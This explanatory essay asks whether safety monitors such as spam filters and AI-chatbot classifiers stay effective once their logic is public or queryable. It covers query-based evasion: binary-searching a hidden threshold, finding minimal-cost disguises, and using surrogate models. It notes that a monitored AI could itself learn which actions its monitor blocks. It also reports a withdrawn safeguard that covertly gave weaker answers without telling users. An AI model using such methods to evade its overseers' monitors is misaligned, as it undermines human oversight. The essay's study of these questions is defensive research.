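# Can a safety monitor stay effective once its decision logic is public or queryable?

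## What is a safety monitor, and when is it public or queryable?

A safety monitor is a filter, classifier or reviewer that labels inputs, outputs or actions as harmful or acceptable and triggers a response to the harmful ones. Email providers use monitors to catch spam, companies use them to catch malicious software, and AI chatbot developers use them to catch requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents as a second system that reads the interaction and flags anything harmful. A monitor is separate from what it monitors, and it may be a much simpler program or a person.

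Some of the people a safety monitor watches will try to learn how to evade it. Someone who can read its rules, or repeatedly send it test messages and see the results, can search for a harmful message that it accepts. Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a cipher should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. It is much less clear whether a monitor can come close to that standard, and the answer depends a good deal on who the adversary is and what they can see.

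### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, is a simple example of the mechanism. Each of its rules tests for one feature of an email and carries a score. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the program adds up the scores of the rules that match and marks the email as spam if the total reaches a threshold. The default threshold is 5.0, which the developers consider "quite aggressive"; they advise internet providers, who handle other people's mail, to use something like 8.0 or 10.0. In one example from the guide, a spam message scores 1.3 on a system with a threshold of 9.0, so the filter lets it through.

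A virus scanner does the same job for files. It may compare a file with patterns from known malicious programs, inspect the code without running it, or watch what the code does when it runs.

A third, newer example comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitor that the researchers' employer, Anthropic, developed for its chatbot Claude. The monitor is a smaller AI model that judges the user's request first, then the answer in batches as Claude writes it, taking the request into account each time. For one round of tests, the researchers set the monitor's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

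All three monitors divide the possible inputs into those they accept and those they flag, and the dividing line is called the decision boundary. SpamAssassin's boundary lies where the scores add up to exactly the threshold. A large neural network also has a boundary, though nobody can draw it. A monitor's decision logic is everything that determines where its boundary lies: the written policy, the rules, the features it uses, the threshold, and the weights, which are the numbers a neural network learns in training.

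A monitor's false positives are the harmless inputs it flags, and its false negatives are the harmful inputs it accepts. Apache SpamAssassin's *FP%/FN% Percentages* lists 9 false positives among 29,452 legitimate emails (0.03%) and 688 false negatives among 27,908 spam messages (2.47%) in one test at the default threshold. The imbalance is deliberate. *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* notes that, for most people, losing a legitimate email is much worse than getting an advertisement in the inbox.

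The preference reverses when the harm could be a biological weapon. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company blocked almost all biology questions, including many it knew were harmless. It calls this band of probably harmless but blocked requests a "safety margin". In August it rewrote the classifier's rulebook and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that blocks on biology questions fell by about 85% in testing. Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, but retraining can change how the classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones and sometimes reduce both.

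### Why a defender cannot simply lower the threshold

A monitor can miss fewer harmful requests by flagging more, but when harmful requests are rare, most of its flags can be false alarms. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor flags 95% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the harmless ones. It catches 95 harmful requests and misses 5, but it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Of its roughly 5,095 flags, only about one in 54 is correct.

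The share of flags that are correct is the monitor's precision. *PhreshPhish* (2025), which presents a dataset of phishing websites, gives the general formula, in which recall is the share of harmful inputs caught and the base rate is the share of all inputs that are harmful:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With the numbers above, that is 0.000095 divided by 0.0050945, or about 1.9%. Suppose the defender lowers the threshold, so that the monitor catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests but flags 2% of the harmless ones (invented figures, but a plausible trade). The monitor then catches four more harmful requests and raises about 15,000 more false alarms. A human reviewer who spent two minutes on each additional false alarm would need about 500 hours. If the monitor refuses flagged requests outright, those 15,000 harmless requests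 go unanswered.

This is an old finding in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that an intrusion detector is limited by its false-alarm rate rather than by its ability to spot intrusions. In the SpamAssassin test, about half of the mail was spam, and 99.97% of the filter's flags were correct. If one input in 10,000 were harmful, only about a quarter of the flags from a monitor with the same error rates would be correct.

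A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. Pramod and colleagues report how much their monitors catch while flagging up to 10% of harmless transcripts. A 10% limit is reasonable for comparing research systems, but on a million real requests it would mean about 100,000 false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system silently on real Claude traffic and report that it flagged 0.05%, or 500 per million, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Those percentages include correct flags as well as false alarms.

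A defender can flag more inputs when a mistaken flag does little harm. In the two-stage version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a small classifier screened everything and sent roughly a tenth of the traffic to a slower, more accurate one. The first stage could use a very low threshold because a flag led only to further screening, not refusal. Such a flag is an abstention, which refers the input to a system or person better placed to judge it instead of accepting or rejecting it. At the final stage, though, the threshold can't be lowered indefinitely, and some harmful inputs will remain on the accepted side of the boundary. Evasion means changing a harmful input until it is accepted while keeping it harmful.

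### Degrees of exposure

How hard a monitor is to evade depends partly on what the adversary can see. "Public" can mean several different situations, listed here roughly from least to most exposed.

1. Nothing known. The adversary has no policy, no rules and no verdicts. Total ignorance is rarer than it sounds. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey of attacks on machine learning, point out that even a so-called zero-knowledge attacker knows what task the classifier performs, and so has some idea of its training data.
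2. Written policy published. In July 2026 Anthropic published four categories of cybersecurity request, from prohibited to benign, with examples of each. A reader learns what the company wants Fable 5's classifiers to block, but not where they make mistakes.
3. Training data or method known. Cunningham and colleagues explain that they train their classifiers on synthetic examples, guided by a written set of rules. With knowledge of this sort an adversary may be able to train a rough copy and study that instead.
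4. Verdicts visible. The adversary can submit inputs and learn whether the monitor flagged them. This is query access, also called black-box access, and it turns the monitor into an oracle, a source of verdicts that the adversary can consult repeatedly. One verdict gives away little; a long series may give away much more.
5. Scores visible. A score shows how close an input came to the threshold, so the adversary can tell whether a change helped even when the verdict stays the same. SpamAssassin can write the score, the threshold and the names of the matching rules into an email's header.
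6. Rules or weights in hand. This is full access, or white-box access. The adversary can study the monitor offline, for as long as they like, without the defender noticing. SpamAssassin's developers hand its standard rules and scores to anyone who downloads it.

Security through obscurity is protection that depends on keeping the adversary near the top of this list. The order is approximate because it mixes what an adversary knows with what an adversary can do. For example, a spammer may see thousands of verdicts without having read a policy. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, treats knowledge and capabilities separately in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

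Verdicts usually get out without anyone deciding to publish them, because a blocked user knows about the block. When Gmail rejects an email, it returns an error message to the sending side. The messages Google lists include one for mail that is "likely unsolicited" and others that cite the content or the sender's poor reputation. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, error codes help senders find out why a message failed and fix it, but dishonest senders receive the same information. Fable's users likewise see a notice when a classifier diverts their request to a weaker model.

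A defender can try to hide the verdict. Fable 5 launched with one hidden safeguard, for requests about building frontier AI models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model would still answer such requests, but would deliberately answer them less effectively and without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and a day after the release the company said it would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company on why hiding it was attractive: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". An invisible one could be narrower and quicker to ship. The concealment would still have been partial, since a user who knows the subject well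 may notice a bad answer. Many verdicts leak through their consequences in this way. For example, someone who planted a malicious file can tell that a scanner caught it because the program never ran.

### Three adversaries

The most familiar adversary is a person trying to get something past a safety monitor, such as a spammer or a chatbot user who wants a forbidden answer. This person has a particular goal and limited patience, and risks losing an account. Many such people never test the monitor. Those who test it and change tactics based on how it responds are adaptive adversaries.

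Monitors face a different problem when attackers can buy testing from specialists. Biggio and Roli describe an underground economy in which automated tools produce new variants of an attack that people with little skill can use. In such a market, one specialist can spend weeks studying a monitor and spread the cost over hundreds of customers. A supplier of spammers may therefore be able to afford to get past a defence that would exhaust any single spammer. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an AI model that bypass its safeguards, takes this into account by rating a technique as more serious if it is easy to obtain or needs little skill to use.

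The third adversary is the AI system being monitored. Pramod and colleagues distinguish misuse, where the danger comes from a user or a malicious document, from what researchers call AI control, where the agent itself is the source of harm. Such a system would not need to seek an oracle if it could already see from its ordinary work which actions the monitor blocks. The usual deterrents also don't obviously apply, since a company cannot bill the system or close its account.

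### What counts as effective

No monitor catches everything. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, though the company says its classifiers make successful jailbreaks very costly and laborious to produce. If "effective" meant perfect, even secret monitors would be ineffective. Axelsson's requirement that a detector catch a substantial percentage of intrusions at an acceptable false-alarm rate is more useful, but it leaves out what happens when the adversary adapts.

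A monitor can be useful against adaptive adversaries if it makes their attacks take more skilled labour, require more money or produce worse results. Anthropic charges for some refused requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, according to its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of a kind that had got past an earlier classifier and measured how each attack's disguise affected the chatbot's reasoning. Its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other, so an adversary who gets through reaches a less capable assistant. The gap between the two results suggests that a better disguise might reduce accuracy even less.

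The scope of a jailbreak also matters. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour. A universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards across most harmful requests in a domain, so whoever finds one can reuse it instead of finding a new jailbreak for each request.

Delaying an attacker is useful in itself, as long as the monitor raises its flag in time. In one transcript from Pramod and colleagues, an AI agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor that raised its first flag at message 71 would be correct but nearly useless. Slowing the search for a weakness also helps, because it gives the defender a chance to notice the probing and retrain the monitor.

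A monitor with public rules can still prevent harm, even if it stops only the people who do not adapt to those rules. SpamAssassin caught 97.5% of the spam in the test described above, with rules that anyone could download. Because the test used spam that already existed, the result is little evidence about spammers who consult the current rules while writing each message, but it is decent evidence about everyone else.

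A fair test of exposure therefore compares the same monitor when hidden and when exposed, at the same false-positive rate. It measures how much exposure reduces the time and resources needed for evasion, and how many adversaries take advantage of that. A single successful evasion shows very little until we know what resources it took and whether others can reuse it.

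## Does Kerckhoffs's principle apply to a classifier?

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher. The second is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* translates the first half of this requirement as "The method must not need to be kept secret"; the second half adds that it should cause no trouble if the enemy gets hold of the method. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, later shortened the idea to "The enemy knows the system."

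Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a designer should assume that the enemy already has a copy of the cipher and make its security depend only on the key. The principle does not require anyone to publish the cipher. Kerckhoffs's third requirement is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will. If the enemy captures a cipher machine that meets these requirements, the army only has to change its keys, whereas it would need a new machine if the security depended on keeping the design secret.

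The secret in a modern cipher is small, random and easy to replace. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A computer testing a trillion per second would need roughly 10^19 years to try them all, and if the cipher is sound, knowing the algorithm does not shorten the search by much. Keys are also independent of one another. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives the example of an eavesdropper who finds a key that Bob left on his desk. The eavesdropper can now read Bob's messages but is no closer to reading Alice's, although Alice uses the same cipher.

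Machine-learning researchers have adopted the principle too. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) tell anyone who proposes a defence for a classifier to assume that the adversary knows exactly how it works. They allow the defender a small secret if the defender can efficiently generate a new one after a leak and an adversary can't extract any information about it by querying the system. Fresh randomness for each input qualifies, but a fixed random number added to every output does not, because anyone who knows what an output would have been without it can recover the number by subtraction.

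### Looking for the key

A classifier's weights are the obvious candidate for its key, because most companies already keep them secret, but they are a poor match for Carlini and colleagues' two tests. Every verdict depends on the weights and so reveals a little about them. Replacing them means retraining the model, and the new model will probably learn much the same boundary, because the task and most of the training data are the same. Most attacks that worked on the old model would then still work on the new one.

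According to *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), different models often make many of the same errors, so an input that fools an adversary's own model is also likely to fool a hidden one. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested this on image classifiers in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. The attacker never saw the target's weights or queried it for practice, but altered images using a different model, called a surrogate, and then submitted them once. Ordinary classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, normally got 6% of the images wrong. Under attack, they got an average of 77% wrong across nine methods.

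So the secrecy of the weights gave those classifiers very little protection. Classifiers trained to resist such attacks did much better. Their average error rate rose from 12% to between 15% and 21%, depending on the surrogate. These are image models, so the size of these effects may not carry over to spam filters or chatbot safeguards. I still expect the general pattern to hold wherever different monitors are trained on the same task with similar data.

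The threshold looks more promising as a secret because it is a single number that the defender can change in seconds, but the rate of wrongful refusals the defender will accept limits the choice of values. If a company will tolerate refusing only one harmless request in a thousand, the threshold has to be close to the value that produces that rate, so an adversary who assumes a sensible setting will be approximately right.

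Some researchers have tried to add a secret key to the classifier. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) describes a classifier with a secret component and assumes that the attacker knows everything else, including the training data. A similar design in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to scramble each image before it reaches the model. The model is trained on images scrambled with that key, so changing the key requires retraining. A classifier can instead use fresh randomness for each verdict, which takes less work than changing a key but has its own problems.

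Even with a good secret, a monitor would differ from a cipher in another way. Nearly every wrong key fails against a cipher, but a monitor that catches 95% of harmful requests accepts one in twenty. Those misses are not spread evenly, so twenty attempts at the same request may all fail. Still, an adversary who can use any one of a large number of mistakes is in a far better position than one who must find a single key out of 10^38.

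A monitor may get worse at its job when people know how it works. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue that AI developers should learn from the computer security community's long experience with openness. But they acknowledge that many AI systems rely on a measurable stand-in for what their designers care about, and that people who know the measure can aim at it directly. They know of no good analogue to this problem in security research. A spam filter that relies on certain phrases becomes less useful once spammers know the phrases, whereas a cipher encrypts just as well after everyone has read its description.

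### When does secrecy help?

The lack of a proper key doesn't mean that a monitor's defender should keep everything secret, because some secrets last much longer than others. Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, starts *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) from two slogans that can't both be right in general. Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, and soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Swire wrote that he accepted Kerckhoffs's assumption for ciphers and was asking "how generalizable is that assumption?"

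His model considers separately how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Publishing the location of a minefield helps attackers and does little for defenders, so armies keep it secret. Publishing source code may tell attackers little that they couldn't have found out, while letting outsiders find and fix mistakes. A warning to banks about a new kind of fraud helps both sides, and disclosing information that is already public helps neither.

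The size of the first effect depends largely on whether the attacker is effectively attacking for the first time. Swire's example is a pit covered with leaves, which works well against a trespasser new to the path but badly against one who has seen the leaves give way. The value of hiding the pit therefore depends on how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each one, whether they share what they learn, and how often the defender moves the pit.

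Most monitors are in a bad position because attackers can try many times. A spammer can send thousands of variants of an email, and a chatbot user can rephrase a request all afternoon. But someone who wants to plant a malicious file in one particular company, and who will lose their access at the first alarm, is close to being a first-time attacker. Not knowing how the company's scanner works could be a real obstacle.

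How much an attacker learns from each attempt depends on what the monitor does when it catches something. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which can record a hundred trespassers without any of them noticing. A monitor that refuses a request is like the pit, and one that quietly passes the conversation to a human reviewer is more like the camera. The quiet monitor doesn't stop the harmful answer, though, and attackers can start to work out what it detects once the defender acts on what it recorded. After the Allies broke the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, the Germans might have worked out what had happened if every convoy had steered around their submarines. Similarly, a company that bans a user minutes after a suspicious message more or less reveals which message prompted the ban. Waiting three weeks reveals less but gives the user three more weeks to do harm.

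Defenders can easily misjudge this factor. In *Swire on Disclosure*, the security specialist Adam Shostack thought it harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and warned that a low estimate leads to bad decisions, such as "that'll take them weeks to figure out". Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate.

News of a weakness does not always spread quickly among attackers. Swire pointed out in 2001 that it could cross the internet in an hour, but the security experts he interviewed told him that it often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were following a script and didn't know how to repair it if a step failed. Keeping details secret can stop such people even when it would not stop an expert. Similarly, a way of evading a monitor can reach thousands of unskilled users if it works when simply copied, but it will spread more slowly if it needs careful adjustment for each request.

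The last factor is how fast the defence changes. If the defender digs new pits in random places every night, a map from the day before is useless, and attackers know no more about where the pits are than they did on their first attempt. Swire suggested that software companies might ship "five or fifty or five million separate versions" of a program, so that an attack on one copy would not necessarily work on the rest. He also noted drawbacks, including unexpected conflicts with other software.

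Retraining can move a classifier's boundary only so far, because the boundary must still separate harmful inputs from harmless ones, and retraining doesn't change which inputs are harmful. An old evasion will stop working if the new training data covers it, but otherwise there is a fair chance it will still work.

The second effect in Swire's model, the help to defenders, varies more between monitors. He expects disclosure to help most when many separate parties have to put a defence in place and nobody can order them to. SpamAssassin fits this description, since thousands of mail administrators install and adjust it themselves. But when one AI company runs a classifier on its own servers, a private report to that company may achieve as much as a public one.

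Freedom to Tinker's *Security by Obscurity*, a short commentary on the article, reduces the model to the claim that secrecy does little when probing is easy and makes more sense when probing is "impossible, expensive, or pointless". On that reading, a monitor that gives free, instant and unlimited verdicts has already lost much of the benefit of secrecy, so its defender gives up less by publishing the rules than the defender of a monitor that attackers can rarely test.

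### Who finds the flaw first?

The security community's case for openness has rested mostly on experience. Park and Park (2026) set out to give it a theoretical basis in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. (Sunoo Park also co-wrote the paper by Hall and colleagues.) They model a contest between honest people who look for flaws to report and malicious people who look for flaws to exploit or sell.

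The simplest version has two searchers and two systems, which are identical except that one is open and the other closed. Each searcher is malicious with some fixed probability and picks one system to examine. Examining the open system costs nothing. Examining the closed one has a cost, k, which might represent weeks of reverse engineering or the risk of a lawsuit. If several people examine the same system, the chance that person i finds a flaw first is

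p_i = w(s_i) / (w(s_1) + w(s_2) + … + w(s_n))

Here s_i is the person's skill and w is a weight that increases with skill. Two people with weights of 3 and 1 have chances of 75% and 25%, and a person who searches alone is certain to win. In this model, malicious searchers differ from honest ones only in that a flaw is worth more to them. This seems realistic, because criminals can extort millions with a serious vulnerability, while an honest finder may get a modest reward and some professional credit.

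A searcher will choose the closed system if the value of a flaw, multiplied by the extra chance of finding it first there, is more than k. Suppose k is 3, and a flaw is worth 10 to a malicious searcher and 2 to an honest one. Suppose also that the closed system is less crowded, so moving there raises a searcher's chance of being first from 40% to 90%. The move is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5 to the malicious searcher, who switches to the closed system, but only 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the honest one, who stays with the open system.

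Secrecy has thus deterred the searcher the owner would have wanted, which economists call adverse selection. Park and Park prove that whenever the malicious prize is at least twice k, a flaw found in the closed system is more likely to have been found by a malicious searcher than a flaw found in the open one. If k is more than half the malicious prize, the result can fail, because both searchers may leave the closed system alone. Secrecy can therefore work in this model if it is strong enough to deter the people with the most to gain.

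Results are similar in larger versions with many searchers and many systems. A closed system could be safer overall because fewer people examine it, but that advantage disappears as the number of searchers grows. If an average of five people examine a system, the chance that nobody does is under 1%. With enough searchers, and enough malicious ones who value a flaw very highly, a malicious searcher is also more likely, in absolute terms, to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

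The proofs assume that at least some honest searchers can examine the open system at no cost, which fits monitors less well. Park and Park say that their results do not immediately extend to a setting where every searcher has a small cost. Reading SpamAssassin's rules takes almost no effort, but if a company published the weights of a large classifier, an honest researcher would still have to do a lot of expensive work to examine it.

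A bigger problem is that a classifier's flaws are harder to repair after an honest person finds them. Park and Park count such a discovery as a good outcome because the finder reports the flaw and the owner can fix it, but they leave the repair out of their model. That is often reasonable for an ordinary software bug, because a programmer can correct the faulty line and the attack stops working on every copy that gets the update. A reported evasion of a classifier is only one example of a mistake. Training on it and on similar examples helps, but other mistakes will remain and the retraining may create new ones. Published repairs have a poor track record. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers had quickly found errors in most papers proposing defences.

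A small extension of the model shows why this matters. Let G and B be the chances that an honest or a malicious person finds a particular flaw first. Let f be the share of reported flaws that the owner manages to fix, and r the chance that a malicious person later rediscovers a flaw that is still there. The chance that someone eventually exploits the flaw is

B + G × (1 − f) × r

In an invented example, honest searchers find a flaw before attackers do 70% of the time in an open system and 50% of the time in a closed one. If the owners fix every reported flaw, the chance of exploitation is 30% for the open system and 50% for the closed one. If they fix only a quarter, attackers may rediscover the rest, with a 90% chance in the open system and 40% in the closed one, which is harder to search. The chance of exploitation then rises to 77% for the open system and 65% for the closed one, so the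 closed system is safer. With these rediscovery rates, the open system is safer only if the owners fix more than about 53% of reported flaws.

The reversal happens only because rediscovery is easier in the open system. If r were the same for both, the open system would stay ahead for any value of f above zero. So the argument against secrecy still holds in some circumstances when repairs are imperfect, but it gets weaker as repairs get worse. Swire noticed the extreme case in the history of diplomatic codes, which included periods when the best codebreakers could read anything the best codemakers produced. A government that revealed its system then would have helped its enemies without learning how to make a better one.

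Still, defenders can benefit from hearing about a flaw they cannot fix. Hall and colleagues describe how researchers identified people in supposedly anonymous data that companies and governments had published, including Netflix users' viewing histories. Nobody found a method that gave perfect anonymity, but organisations became less willing to publish sensitive data, and researchers developed better ways to measure the risk. Public evidence that a monitor has weaknesses that are hard to fix could likewise persuade its operator to add other safeguards instead of relying on it.

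How people disclose a flaw also matters. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* studied real attacks on software flaws and found that full disclosure by researchers sped up attacks compared with more limited disclosure. This finding concerns publishing particular flaws, not a system's design, so it does not contradict Park and Park. It suggests that a developer who opens a monitor to scrutiny should arrange for people who find flaws to report them privately first and publish after a delay, as is normal in software security.

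### What does an attacker gain from knowing?

Whereas Park and Park study who looks for flaws, Fenaux and colleagues study how much better an attack becomes when the attacker knows one fact about the defence. They assembled 190 image classifiers and kept the 181 that worked with all nine of their attacks. Some were ordinary models and others were "defended", meaning their developers had tried to make them resist altered images. The attacker used 18 as surrogates and attacked the other 163.

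The main finding was that attacks work better when the surrogate and the target are both defended or both undefended. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the most effective attack raised the error rate by 4.6 percentage points with an undefended surrogate and by 17.2 points with a defended one. An attacker therefore has a reason to find out whether the target is defended.

Fenaux and colleagues measured how much that information helps the attacker by comparing two games. In one, the attacker and the defender choose their models at the same time, so the defender's choice is secret. In the other, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. The following figures give the percentage of images that the target misclassifies under one attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

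| | Target is ordinary | Target is defended |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacker uses an ordinary surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Attacker uses a defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender has to reveal the choice, a defended model is clearly better. The attacker responds with a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. If the choice is secret, the defender can do slightly better by sometimes using an ordinary model, which catches out an attacker who has prepared for a defended one. The best mixture makes the attacker's two options equally good. With q as the probability of using an ordinary model, that means

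58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 21.5% and an error rate of 36.07%. Revealing the choice costs the defender the difference, 0.34 percentage points.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on both image collections. Disclosure caused the defender a loss of 0.02 to 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 cases and no loss in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the loss was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. They conclude that transparency can harm security even when it reveals only whether a model is defended.

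Revealing the choice of model does weaken the defence, but the loss is tiny beside the benefit of having a defence at all. In the example above, choosing a defended model over an ordinary one lowers the error rate by almost 22 points when the attacker knows the choice, about sixty times as much as keeping the choice secret does. Secrecy helps so little partly because an attacker facing any serious defender would assume that the model is defended, and would usually be right.

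The comparison is also designed so that disclosure can only hurt the defender or make no difference, because the games include no honest researchers who might report a weakness, and the defender who moves first must commit to a single model. A defender could instead publish the mixture, "an ordinary model 21.5% of the time", and keep secret only which model is running at the moment. One side's gain is the other's loss in this game, so by standard game theory, publishing the mixture does not hurt the defender. The useful secret is the random draw, which is small and easy to replace. That makes it very close to a key, which Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defender to keep secret.

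These games also provide little evidence about larger disclosures. Fenaux and colleagues assume throughout that the attacker lacks the target's weights and cannot query it repeatedly, and they accept that attacks generally become more effective as the attacker learns more. Revealing a single yes-or-no fact about an image classifier harmed the defense by one percentage point, and revealing the weights could do far more harm.

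### Secrecy as one layer

Few security specialists believe that secrecy is worthless. Hall and colleagues say that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder, because the attacker must first find out how it works. They object to systems that have little other protection. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, takes the same view in its entry on reliance on obscurity. It accepts obscurity as "one small part of defense in depth", the use of several layers of protection, but says that relying on it as the main protection is a significant risk. It also advises designers to consider whether knowing the design would be enough to break the system.

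Many classifiers would be hard to replace securely after a leak, which is a reason to be careful with their weights. A company can reset a leaked password in a minute, but it can't recall a leaked model, and the replacement may share many of its mistakes. The case for keeping the written policy secret is weaker, because users need to know roughly what is forbidden and the policy reveals much less than the weights do.

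If secrecy is allowed as a layer of defense, developers may come to rely on it. Part of the appeal of Anthropic's short-lived hidden safeguard for Fable 5, for example, was that it could be less robust than a visible one. Companies may also want secrecy for commercial reasons. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as two largely independent questions, and a company that cites security may be thinking of competition. Public accountability is a third, separate consideration.

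Kerckhoffs's principle is still useful as a rule for testing a monitor that a developer keeps private. Carlini and colleagues point out that a classifier that resists an adversary with full access will also resist one with less, but the reverse does not hold. A developer can therefore keep the weights from the public but give them, along with the rules and the threshold, to testers who try to get harmful inputs through. If the monitor does much worse against the testers than against outsiders, the difference is roughly the protection that a single leak would remove.

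## How much do a monitor's answers give away?

Suppose a monitor gives every input a score between 0 and 1 and flags those above a hidden threshold, and an adversary can produce an input with any score and see whether it is flagged. If an input scoring 0.5 is flagged, the threshold is below 0.5; otherwise, it is 0.5 or higher. Either answer rules out half the range, and each further answer can halve what remains. After ten answers, the adversary has narrowed the threshold to an interval 1/1,024 wide.

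Narrowing a range of width G to a width of η takes

log₂(G / η)

answers, rounded up. No strategy does better in the worst case, as Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues note in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010). With G = 1 and η = 0.001 the logarithm is 9.97, hence the ten answers. Ten more would locate the threshold to within a millionth.

Random guessing is far slower. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, n random tests narrow it to an interval that averages 2/(n + 2) of the range. Ten tests leave an average of a sixth of the range, and getting down to a thousandth takes about 2,000 tests.

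A threshold is therefore a much weaker secret than a cipher's key. A wrong guess at a 128-bit key rules out only that key, but each answer about a threshold rules out half of the remaining values, so an adversary could find a 128-bit threshold with 128 answers. A defender who moves the threshold every night makes the adversary ask about ten more questions each time. That is no obstacle to an adversary who can query the monitor freely and get instant answers, but it is a serious one for an adversary who loses access at the first flag, since about half of those ten questions will raise one.

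Knowing the threshold isn't enough to evade the monitor, though. Real monitors weigh many features at once, so a spammer who controls the words of an email still has to discover which changes will lower its score. How hard the monitor is to evade depends on how many answers the spammer needs to find a version that passes and still works as spam.

### Finding a cheap disguise

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, were the first to set this problem out formally. Their adversary has an ideal input that the monitor flags, such as the spam email with the best sales pitch, and wants an accepted input that departs from it as little as possible. A cost function, a(x), measures the departure. It might simply count changed words, or it might charge more for removing the product's name than for removing an ordinary word. The adversary starts out knowing one input that the monitor flags and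 one that it accepts. The target is the minimal adversarial cost, or MAC:

MAC = the smallest a(x) among all inputs x that the monitor accepts

Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers "ACRE learnable" (adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some algorithm always finds a minimum-cost evasion with a polynomial number of queries. Polynomial means that the number of queries grows like a fixed power of the number of features n, such as n² or n³, instead of doubling with every feature added. With 100 features, n² is 10,000, while 2^100 is about 10^30. Strictly, the number of queries may also depend on how long it takes to write down the classifier and the two starting inputs. In a looser version, the algorithm only has to find an evasion that costs at most k times the minimum.

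The two main theorems concern linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. SpamAssassin is one, with its rules as the features and their scores as the weights.

- If the features are continuous quantities, an adversary can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the cheapest evasion, for any ε above zero. With ε = 0.01, they pay at most 1% more than the minimum.
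- If the features are yes-or-no and every change costs the same, the guarantee is a factor of 2.

Linear classifiers are vulnerable because a feature has the same weight in every input, so whatever a spammer learns about a word from one email applies to all the others.

The adversary can succeed without learning large parts of the classifier. Lowd and Meek also prove that, with yes-or-no features, deciding whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The factor of 2 still holds because the adversary needs only one good input that the classifier accepts.

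To test this on real data, Lowd and Meek trained two linear spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. One filter used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, two standard ways of setting the weights. Each filter had almost 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer was mostly limited to words from a fixed list, and each word added or obfuscated counted equally as a change. Lowd and Meek ran 1,000 searches for every combination of filter and list.

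| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 most frequent words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 most frequent words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
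| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

Over half of these searches found a change within 17% of the smallest one that would evade the filter, and none exceeded that minimum by more than 50%. The table leaves out the searches that failed at the first step, 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could probably get most of them to succeed by starting from a different pair of emails.

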